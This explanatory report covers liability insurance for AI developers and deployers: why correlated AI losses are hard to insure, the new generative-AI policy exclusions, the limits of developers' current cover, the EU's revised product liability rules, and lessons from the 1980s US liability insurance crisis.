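# What happens to AI developers when liability risk becomes uninsurable

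## What does liability insurance do, and when is a risk uninsurable?

Under a liability insurance contract, an insurer pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed, up to an agreed limit. Surgeons, carmakers, shipowners and software companies buy it, and many could hardly trade without it because business customers often refuse suppliers that have no proof of cover. Companies that build AI need it too. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, may face claims from users, bystanders and authors whose work they used in training. Deployers, which use or resell a developer's model in their own products or work, may face claims from customers when the model gets something wrong. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from standard policies, and the largest developers can buy cover for only a small part of what they might owe. How developers handle the rest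 will determine who pays after a serious accident, and may affect how hard they try to prevent one.

### From a claim to a payment

Under negligence, the usual rule, a company owes compensation only if the injured person shows that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, which applies to some defective products and unusually dangerous activities, the company owes compensation for harm it causes however careful it was. It remains unclear how far either rule applies to AI models. US courts are still working out what standard of care software must meet, and many software suppliers limit their liability by contract, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

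If the company does owe damages, its policy determines which part the insurer pays and which part the company pays. The premium is the price of the cover, usually for a year. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides a suitable premium into the expected losses, a safety loading in case losses turn out worse than the insurer estimated, and a charge for expenses. *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (Gollier, 2005) puts transaction costs at up to 30% of the premium in lines such as motor insurance. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. It saves the insurer the cost of handling small claims and gives the policyholder a reason to avoid losses. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy.

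Suppose a company has a retention of $1 million and a limit of $50 million above it, and a court orders it to pay $70 million. The company pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $50 million, and the company must pay the remaining $19 million. If an exclusion applies to the cause of the harm, the company owes the whole $70 million. The insurer may also have bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If the reinsurer has agreed to pay everything above $10 million, the insurer bears $10 million and the reinsurer $40 million. Reinsurance therefore lets insurers accept clients whose possible losses would be too large for them to bear alone. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser see it as a way to place society's largest risks with "those best able to bear them".

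### Why pooling works, and when it fails

An insurer can promise $50 million for a small fraction of that sum because it sells many policies and few of them lead to claims in one year. If an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, it pays ten claims a year on average, or $10 million. Each policyholder therefore has to pay $10,000 a year, before the insurer adds charges for expenses, risk and profit.

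If the claims are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the likelihood of another, the yearly number is rarely far from ten. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims, and more than 20 claims arise in fewer than two years out of a thousand. Premiums of $10 million plus a $10 million reserve will therefore almost always be enough. With 10,000 policies, the average is 100 claims and the standard deviation is about 10, so the standard deviation falls from 31% of the average to 10%. By the law of large numbers, the average loss per policy tends to get closer to its expected value as the pool adds independent policies.

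If all 1,000 policyholders instead suffer their losses together, once in a hundred years on average, each still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, and the expected cost per policy is still $10,000. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion and collects only $10 million in premiums. Saving the premiums doesn't solve the problem, because the fund would take a century to fill and there is nearly a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in the first ten years. Selling more policies doesn't help either, because 10,000 policyholders with simultaneous losses would be owed $10 billion.

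The insurer can find investors who stand ready to cover the missing $990 million. If they want 5% a year for putting their money at risk, that adds about $50 million a year to the $10 million in expected losses, and the premium rises from $10,000 to a little under $60,000. The same charge on the independent pool's $10 million reserve adds $500 to each policy. Losses that tend to happen together, which insurers call correlated losses, are therefore expensive to insure even when everyone agrees on the odds.

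Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes. For AI, there is good reason to worry about correlation because so many businesses rely on so few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could reach thousands of policyholders at once. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who fears a single mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers of the developers face a different problem, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, too few to form a large pool of similar policies.

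### Berliner's criteria, applied to generative AI

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria of insurability in 1982, and insurers still use them to judge new risks. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. One of the actuarial criteria, information asymmetry, involves two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means that people have less reason to take care when someone else pays for the loss. An insurer that cannot observe a policyholder's precautions cannot reward them with a lower premium, so the policyholder gains little by spending on safety. Adverse selection means that the riskiest buyers tend to want cover the most.

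Jia and colleagues scored generative AI, which produces text, images or code, on all nine criteria. They used green for minimal challenges, yellow for some challenges, and red for a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models.

| Criterion | Berliner's requirement | Generative AI in the 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Independent and predictable | Hard to judge while few systems undergo systematic validation |
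| Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Red: faulty code or failures in critical sectors could cause very large losses |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Red: high potential costs from misinformation or regulatory fines |
| Loss frequency | Enough events to learn from | Little data so far, but probably enough events in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | Red: insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them |
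| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes premiums up, which hurts smaller firms |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Consistent with society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are all changing |

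All the red marks are on actuarial criteria, but they don't all have the same effect. An insurer can deal with an excessive maximum loss by setting a low limit, and Biener and colleagues judged the largest cyber losses manageable partly for that reason. A red mark for maximum loss therefore tends to mean that insurers sell small policies, not that they refuse to sell. But a limit on each policy protects the insurer only if the claims do not arrive together. A thousand policies with limits of $10 million each still expose the insurer to $10 billion in claims.

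AI losses vary widely in size, which makes the average loss hard to estimate. CSIS cites Air Canada, which lost 812 Canadian dollars over a false answer from its chatbot, and the AI developer Anthropic, which agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range somewhat overstates the difficulty, because these are very different kinds of failure and an insurer could price them in separate policies. But even within one kind of failure, there are few past claims from which to calculate an average.

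Insurers would like to charge a risk-priced premium, one that falls when the policyholder becomes safer. Information asymmetry prevents this, because insurers who cannot tell safe buyers from unsafe ones have to charge everyone for the average risk. According to Gollier, the safer buyers then find the premium too high and leave, insurers raise it to cover the riskier ones who remain, and in the extreme case the low-risk buyers go without insurance. In Jia and colleagues' survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers, the businesses that used generative AI most, or had already had serious failures with it, showed the most interest in cover, which hints at this pattern.

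*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several remedies available to insurers, including making the policyholder bear part of each loss, pricing each policy individually, monitoring behaviour, requiring certain safety practices, and refusing to pay when the policyholder has broken the terms. Most of these depend on the insurer seeing what the policyholder is doing. CSIS treats information asymmetry as the most fundamental failure and argues that all the others become easier to fix once insurers can check what their clients do. That seems right for pricing but less convincing for the size of the loss, since an insurer with perfect knowledge of a model would still face thousands of simultaneous claims if the model failed.

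Jia and colleagues call the scores inherently subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They also had in mind businesses in general, most of which use generative AI but do not build it. A frontier developer probably does worse on maximum loss than the table suggests, because many deployers' products may rely on one developer's model.

A poor score also does not rule out a market. When Biener and colleagues applied the same criteria to 994 recorded cyber incidents, they found serious problems with interrelated losses, scarce data and information asymmetry, yet insurers were already selling about $1.3 billion of cyber cover a year in the United States. This is only partly encouraging for AI, because cyber risk passed on maximum and average loss, where generative AI is marked red. A policy with a $50 million limit would have paid 92% of the recorded cyber losses in full.

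### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

Actuarial criteria do not fully predict what insurers will sell. Gollier notes that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, once sold cover against the capture of the Loch Ness monster, and that ordinary insurers covered the launch of the Ariane V rocket without any data on its failures. But nobody sells insurance against divorce, although divorces are common enough for the law of large numbers to apply. Gollier therefore defines a risk as uninsurable if no transfer of it would benefit both buyer and seller, and as partly uninsurable if they can agree on only some of the transfers that would benefit them both.

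In discussions of AI, "uninsurable" describes three different situations. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and, each year, a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $50 billion. Such accidents would cost an average of $500 million a year.

A risk is most clearly uninsurable when insurers will not cover it, whatever the developer offers to pay. CSIS reports that a growing number of US insurers are securing the right to decline risks from businesses that use AI.

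A developer can truthfully describe itself as insured even when its cover is far below the possible loss, so the gap is easy to overlook. If insurers will sell it a limit of at most $500 million, they would pay 1% of the cost of a $50 billion accident. This corresponds to Gollier's partly uninsurable risk.

Even when an insurer is willing to sell cover, the price may be more than anyone will pay. If investors have to stand ready with $50 billion and again want 5% a year, they charge about $2.5 billion, which brings the premium to about $3 billion. The developer has little reason to pay that because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. After an accident that caused $50 billion of harm, it would hand over its $20 billion and go bankrupt, leaving $30 billion unpaid. Its owners stand to lose $200 million a year on average, so even a premium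 of $500 million, with no loadings, would cost them more than it saved. A cautious board might well pay something above $200 million for peace of mind, but it is unlikely to pay fifteen times as much. Trout and colleagues argue that cover stays theoretical unless insurers can reliably profit from it at premiums that customers will pay.

A law requiring developers to buy liability insurance could get them to buy expensive coverage, but it could not by itself make insurers offer coverage where none is available.

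Whether a risk is insurable can change, because it depends on how much capital insurers have and how much they are willing to put at stake, as well as on the risk itself. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that larger ones are nearly uninsurable. The hypothetical $50 billion accident is probably one of these larger catastrophes. Insurers can also quickly become unwilling to cover a risk. They covered terrorism until the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then withdrew so abruptly that major construction projects stopped.

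Cover has grown in other lines of insurance. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits, and the market took roughly 20 years to mature. Jia and colleagues expect generative AI to follow a similar path as insurers gain experience. Trout and colleagues are less sure that experience will be enough. They say the length of the tasks that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) can complete doubles about every four months, so statistics on past losses are out of date before insurers can use them, and that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They still think policies worth billions of dollars for AI agents are achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and test systems directly. Both groups have a stake in the answer, since the Geneva Association represents insurers and Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business.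 For losses on the scale of the invented accident, even these optimists look beyond ordinary insurers to governments and a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders.

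## How much liability cover can AI developers buy today?

A frontier developer can probably buy a few hundred million dollars of liability cover, much less than one such developer has agreed to pay in a single settlement. Most deployers already have some cover for AI under policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind, but insurers are now obtaining the right to remove it.

### Silent cover for deployers

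Most US businesses of any size carry a commercial general liability policy. Coverage A of the standard version pays for bodily injury and property damage that the business causes to others. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. Many companies add errors and omissions insurance for faulty professional work, directors' and officers' insurance for claims against their managers, and cyber insurance for hacking and data breaches.

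Few of these policies mention AI. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure the customer, Coverage A treats this as a bodily injury like any other, so the insurer has to pay what the shop owes. Lawyers call this silent cover because the contract neither expressly covers AI nor excludes it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

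Silent cover extends beyond injuries, though how far is uncertain. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that directors' and officers' insurance may pay when a company has overstated what its AI can do, and that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts business. CSIS reproduces a table from Jia and colleagues that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 count as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. CSIS interprets this as a sign that insurers are retreating, which seems too strong, because an employment policy, for example, has never paid for patent claims, and a business needs only one policy to cover each kind of loss. Bodily injury, privacy breaches and discriminatory hiring are each covered by at least one line, but some other AI risks are covered by none.

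### What an exclusion changes

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US general liability insurers use as the basis for their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms that exclude generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes generative AI claims under both Coverage A and Coverage B. Form CG 40 48 excludes them only under Coverage B, so the insurer would still pay for an injured customer but not for a chatbot's defamatory answer. Form CG 35 08 applies to a separate kind of policy, which covers a company's finished products and completed work, and excludes generative AI claims for bodily injury and property damage.

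The Insurance Services Office's products form, *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the form's definition of generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". That plainly includes chatbots and image generators. It's less clear whether it includes a camera system that sorts good parts from bad ones on a production line, since a verdict of "defective" might or might not count as a response.

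The phrase "arising out of" may cause even more trouble, because US courts have often read it to require only some causal connection. If an engineer uses a chatbot to help draft a specification, and the part later breaks and hurts someone, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI even though a person checked and signed the drawing. Lyons expects new disputes over how much cover the exclusions remove, and no court has yet decided a leading case.

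The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also applies to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. The word "alleged" matters because liability insurers usually pay for the policyholder's lawyers as well as damages, and whether they must pay for the lawyers generally depends on what the plaintiff alleges. Under Berkley's wording, a defendant could lose its insurer-funded legal defence because the complaint mentions AI, even if AI turns out to have played no part.

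### How far the exclusions have spread

Each US state regulates its own insurance market, and insurers in the ordinary market generally have to file new policy wording with the state before using it. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests.

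This figure shows how willing regulators are to approve exclusions, but it shows little about how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer with an approved exclusion still has to decide whether to use it, and normally adds it only when a policy is renewed. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

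George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the specialist insurance firm Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, but his company sells cover to replace what they remove. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, also expects insurers to quickly adopt some kind of AI exclusion in most lines. She adds that broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell, now that nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Lam defends the exclusions because, without them, an underwriter worried about AI might refuse the customer altogether. For a business that uses AI only a little, a general liability policy without AI cover is much better than no policy.

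A deployer that loses its cover can expect little help from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at Anthropic and other developers. So a deployer that pays $200,000 a year for a model and owes $5 million to people its chatbot has injured could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The main exception is intellectual property claims, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to compensate business customers.

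### Specialist policies

Some insurers now sell explicit AI cover. The specialist insurer CFC added it to seven of its product lines in June 2026. The reinsurer Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after evaluating the tool. Testudo, which works through the Lloyd's market, designed a policy for companies that build other firms' generative AI into their operations. The policy covers financial loss from AI errors, infringement and defamation, physical injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of data.

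Testudo's policy is claims-made, meaning it covers claims brought while the policy is in force. Insurers like this for new risks because they don't have to wait years to learn what they owe on old policies. Testudo also promises not to put customers through invasive audits. That makes the policy easier to buy, but the insurer learns less about how the customer uses AI, and this lack of knowledge is one of the main reasons insurers struggle to price the risk. Munich Re's approach avoids this problem but requires a technical evaluation of each product.

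CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is enough to cover most mistakes a deployer is likely to make, but less than half of a $110 million claim such as the defamation claim Google faces over its AI search summaries.

Developers cannot rely on these products. Testudo does not yet sell to them, or to companies that customise a developer's model to create a particular system, arguing that technology errors and omissions policies already cover both. That may be true of a small software company, but the cover available to a frontier developer is small compared with the claims.

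### What the developers have

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the sources disagreed about the amount, so $300 million is best read as the top of a range. The figure is also more than a year old. Even $300 million is small beside the billions that OpenAI's existing copyright suits could cost it. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers, meaning that insurers and reinsurers will not commit enough capital to this kind of risk.

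Anthropic's experience indicates what happens when a claim exceeds the cover. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024 for using pirated books to train its Claude models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported an agreed payment of at least $1.5 billion plus interest. The Associated Press's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) called it the first major AI copyright settlement.

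Insurance did not pay for the whole settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Semafor had reported earlier that Anthropic would pay some of it from its own funds, while CSIS describes all of it as coming from the company's balance sheet. The insurers' share is therefore unclear, but it may well have been small. A policy of the size reported for OpenAI would have covered at most a fifth of the payment. Company policies also often exclude intellectual property claims, as directors' and officers' insurance frequently does (Abrams, 2025).

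Anthropic could afford the rest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so a $300 million policy would add about 0.2% to what it could pay. At this scale, insurance makes little difference to whether the company survives an ordinary lawsuit. However, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and much of its cash is needed for that.

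On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also concedes that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company doubts insurers' expertise as well as their capacity (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other parties' losses without an upper limit.

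Shareholders may sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, so companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable one. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence, but it is consistent with Kalinich's account of the market and with Trout and colleagues' estimate that catastrophes above the low tens of billions of dollars are nearly uninsurable.

### Comparison with airlines and nuclear plants

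Some industries can buy much larger policies. A large company can buy several billion dollars of property or marine cargo cover, and large airlines commonly buy liability cover of around $1 billion to $2 billion per accident. An airline's largest plausible claim is fairly easy to estimate. For example, 300 passengers at $5 million each come to $1.5 billion, plus damage to anything the aircraft hits. Insurers also have decades of accident records, and an international treaty settles most questions about what airlines owe passengers.

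Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI. US law requires the owner of each reactor site to buy $500 million of private liability insurance, roughly the amount private insurers are willing to supply. Reactors are few, regulators inspect them closely, and the rules on who pays after an accident are well established. Yet after almost seventy years of commercial operation, the private limit is still in the same range as the limit reported for OpenAI.

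| Cover or cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy for one deployer | up to $25–50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover (disputed) | up to $300 million |
| Private liability cover for one US nuclear site | $500 million |
| Liability cover of a large airline, per accident | about $1–2 billion |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Accident at the invented developer | $50 billion |

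The nuclear comparison suggests that better data and clearer law may raise the limits on cover for AI developers, but not close to the worst possible loss. Private insurers have had a long time to learn about reactors, and the possible size of an accident still restricts how much cover they offer.

### Why insurers hold back

Insurers have few past losses to learn from. CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against US businesses in 2025, and the Stanford AI Index counted 362 AI incidents that year. Both numbers are rising quickly, but insurers can learn little about the cost of a lawsuit until it ends, which can take years. The cases also vary widely. Insurance Journal, using figures from the broker Gallagher, reports that patent claims make up 11.9% of AI lawsuits, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and misuse of personal data 10.2%. An insurer pricing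 copyright risk can therefore learn from only about one case in nine. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it found that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected so little information about their customers' use of AI.

The law is just as unsettled. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about alleged bias in hiring software, is against the company that supplied the tool to employers, and its outcome may affect how courts divide responsibility between those who build models and those who apply them. In copyright, US law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. A developer that wilfully copied 100,000 books could therefore owe anything from $75 million to $15 billion, or nothing if the court found that the copying was fair use. Anthropic's settlement gives insurers one figure to work from, but other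 courts don't have to follow it.

These problems should ease as courts decide cases and claims accumulate. The dependence of so many businesses on a few models is harder to fix. One faulty update could bring claims from many policyholders at once, and limits on individual policies give insurers little protection against that.

A property insurer limits how many claims it faces at once by restricting how many houses it covers on one flood plain. An AI insurer could in principle restrict how many customers it covers that rely on the same model, but it often does not know which models its customers or their software suppliers use. Even if it did, there are too few leading models for it to spread its customers very widely. CSIS cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disabled computers at many unrelated companies at once, as a precedent in ordinary software. Lyons describes a smaller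 version inside a single firm, where a badly calibrated vision system passes an entire run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

Not every failure of a shared model would have this effect, because deployers use models for different purposes and with different safeguards. A flaw that affects legal research may never appear in customer service. But insurers have very little evidence about how often a fault spreads across customers, so a cautious insurer will assume that it could.

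### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026, through national laws that each member state has to pass. Like the 1985 directive, it makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It also expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which had long been in doubt. A developer can also be liable when another company builds its model into a product. If a toy maker puts a chatbot in a doll, and a defect in the model leads the doll to give a child dangerous instructions, the family may be able to claim from both the toy maker and the developer.

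Several changes make claims easier to win or increase the damages a company may owe. Claimants can now recover for the loss of personal data files and for medically recognised psychological damage, which matters in claims that a chatbot worsened a user's mental illness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects introduced after the sale by software updates under its control.

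The old directive also let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at €70 million or more. The new one removes that option, which is probably the most important change for an insurer worried about thousands of claims over one model. A company also cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. The twelve-months-of-fees clause still matters between a developer and its business customer, but it does not affect a claim by the family with the doll.

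Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. It doesn't cover copyright infringement, defamation, discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would have made no difference to Anthropic's settlement. Models already on the market stay under the old rules unless the developer modifies them substantially. Because frontier developers release new models every few months, most of the models Europeans use will probably come under the new rules fairly soon.

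### Which risks are uninsurable today

Insurers now mostly cover a deployer's ordinary mistakes. Where an exclusion removes this silent cover, many deployers can buy a specialist policy with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Some will find the price too high or fail the insurer's checks, and small firms are likely to fare worst. Their risk is still insurable in principle, and both prices and insurers' decisions may change as the market grows.

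AI developers can only partly insure against lawsuits over injuries or errors attributed to their models. A frontier developer can buy cover up to perhaps a few hundred million dollars and has to pay for any losses above that itself, so OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered paying claims with investors' money or setting up their own insurers. The EU directive will lead to more of these claims before insurers have had time to work out what to charge for covering them.

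Insurers come closer to refusing outright to cover copyright claims over past training, and few are likely to sell new cover for them at a sensible price. Insurance works for events that may or may not happen, but a developer that has already copied books knows what it did, and only the court's response is uncertain.

Developers can insure only the first small part of a catastrophic loss. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would reduce the unpaid harm from the hypothetical developer's accident from $30 billion to $29.7 billion.

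## What do companies do when insurers withdraw?

American businesses faced a similar gap in coverage in the mid-1980s, when liability insurers raised prices steeply, cut limits and stopped selling to some trades. Some companies dropped products, some paid claims themselves, and many asked legislators to limit their liability. AI developers have begun to respond in much the same ways, and the outcome depends heavily on how much money a company has.

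### The crisis of 1985 and 1986

According to Wikipedia's *Liability insurance crisis*, US premiums for general liability insurance rose from about $6.5 billion in 1984 to $19.5 billion in 1987. Buyers often paid more for less cover. According to *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, insurers cut the limit for Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million, and Mississauga, Canada, paid twice its old premium while its limit fell from $15 million to $7 million. Mississauga therefore paid more than four times as much per dollar of cover. This slightly overstates the price rise, because small claims are more common than large ones, so the first few million dollars of cover in any policy cost the most.

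Some insurers also began to subtract legal costs from the policy limit, so a city with a $4 million policy that spent $1 million on lawyers had only $3 million left for the injured person. Many switched from policies that covered any harm done during the year, however late the claim arrived, to the claims-made policies that some AI insurers now favour.

*The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* reports that some businesses and professionals could not get cover at any price. Day-care centres, nurse-midwives and ski resorts had particular trouble. Insurers often refused to cover a whole trade, including members who had never had a claim.

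### Tort law or insurers' capital?

In *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987), George Priest, a law professor at Yale, blamed the courts. He argued that judges had been making companies liable for more and more injuries, partly on the theory that a company can insure itself and spread the cost through its prices. Some companies' expected claims rose far more than others', so the members of each insurance pool came to differ more in risk. Suppose members once expected claims of $8,000 to $12,000 a year, and now expect $8,000 to $72,000. The average premium rises from $10,000 to about $40,000, and a company that still expects $8,000 does better to leave and pay its own claims. Its departure sets off the adverse selection that Gollier describes, and eventually the insurer closes the pool.

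In *The Liability Crisis and the Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets* (1988), the economist Ralph Winter argued that insurers cannot quickly raise capital at a reasonable cost. They need capital to back the policies they sell, so after heavy losses they have to sell less cover and charge more until profits rebuild their capital.

The timing supports Winter's explanation. Courts had been expanding liability since the 1960s, which doesn't easily explain why prices jumped in 1985. But insurers had just been through several years of heavy losses, and late in 1984 European reinsurers reduced the cover they offered to American insurers, partly because the strong dollar had increased their dollar obligations relative to their capital in marks or francs. The market recovered within two or three years, although the courts had not reversed themselves.

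Falling interest rates explain another part of the rise in premiums. Insurers invest premiums until they have to pay claims, which in liability insurance can take many years. To pay $100 in five years, an insurer needs $57 today if it earns 12% a year, but $71 if it earns 7%. A fall from 12% to 7% would justify a 25% increase in premiums, far less than the threefold increase that occurred.

Priest's theory better explains why insurers turned away entire trades, since a general shortage of capital, as in Winter's theory, should raise prices for everyone. The European reinsurers were also worried about American courts. Yet the data on lawsuits are mixed. Product liability cases in federal courts rose from 1,579 in 1974 to 13,554 in 1985, but many of these concerned asbestos, and in the 13 states that kept suitable records, injury suits grew only about as fast as the population between 1978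 and 1984. A theory about American courts also has trouble explaining Mississauga's experience, although some scholars reply that Canadian law was moving in the same direction. When Winter later tested the capital theory on several decades of US data, he did not find the expected link between low capital and high prices in the 1980s, possibly because the figures left out foreign reinsurers.

Some people suspected collusion. In 1988 a group of states sued insurers, reinsurers and the Insurance Services Office, which now publishes the generative AI exclusions, alleging that they had conspired to change the standard policy. The Supreme Court let much of the case go ahead in 1993, and the defendants later settled. But the suit was about the wording of policies, and collusion over wording would not by itself have tripled premiums.

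The most plausible explanation of the 1980s crisis is that insurers dropped trades because their liability was uncertain, and that a shortage of capital determined the timing. Global reinsurance capital reached a record in 2025, so a general shortage cannot explain the AI exclusions, which reflect insurers' doubts about the risk itself. A few profitable years ended that crisis, but they probably won't bring cover to AI developers, because profits don't resolve those doubts.

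### What firms did without cover

Some companies withdrew products. In January 1986 the drug company G.D. Searle stopped selling its Copper-7 contraceptive device in the US, citing the cost of lawsuits and the lack of insurance, although regulators still considered the device safe. Other companies kept selling and raised their prices to cover expected claims. Doctors did some of both. Large industrial companies founded two insurers of their own, ACE and XL.

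Two surveys by the Conference Board, a business research group, give different impressions of how much liability affected companies. In 1987, about two-thirds of the risk managers surveyed at large companies said that liability costs added 1% or less to their prices. A year later, 47% of the chief executives surveyed said that liability had led them to discontinue products. Both groups could have answered honestly, since a company can drop one risky product while liability barely affects the prices of its others. Chief executives were also lobbying for changes in the law and had reason to emphasise the damage. Risk managers may have had some reason to play down the costs, since their job was to control them.

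The lobbying led dozens of states to pass tort reform statutes, which limit damages or make suits harder to win. Many of these states had never had such a law for injury claims in general.

### Light aircraft

Liability was an unusually severe problem for makers of small aircraft because they could be sued over crashes in planes they had sold thirty years earlier. By the manufacturers' count, the industry's yearly liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to $210 million in 1985. Over the same period, US shipments fell from a record 17,811 aircraft to about 2,000. Manufacturers had to spread the rising cost of accidents in the old fleet over fewer new sales, so liability costs per new aircraft rose from about $1,300 to more than $100,000, too much to add to the price of a small plane.

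Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 but kept building business jets, whose higher prices could absorb the cost of liability. Its competitor Piper dropped its liability insurance under a new owner in the late 1980s to make itself a less attractive target for lawyers. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

Liability was only one cause of the collapse. Most of the fall in shipments came before the insurance crisis, during a period of recession, high interest rates and expensive fuel. Buyers could also choose from thousands of good used planes. But Cessna's management said it would return to making piston aircraft if Congress limited its liability for old ones, which gave critics a way to test its explanation.

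The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most suits against the manufacturer of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft is 18 years old, unless it was in scheduled passenger service. Installing a new part restarts the 18 years for that part. People injured on the ground and passengers on medical flights can still sue, and the act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled regulators about a defect. Cessna resumed production in 1996, and US shipments of general aviation aircraft rose from 928 in 1994 to about 2,800 in 2000. A long economic boom contributed to the rise, but output never came near the level of 1978.

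The law also made it possible to study how accident rates change when a manufacturer is no longer liable. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the 18-year cut-off to compare aircraft that were still covered by product liability with those that were not. Aircraft were less likely to have an accident after they lost this cover. Pilots and owners also took more precautions, which suggests that they had been somewhat less careful when they or their families could sue the manufacturer.

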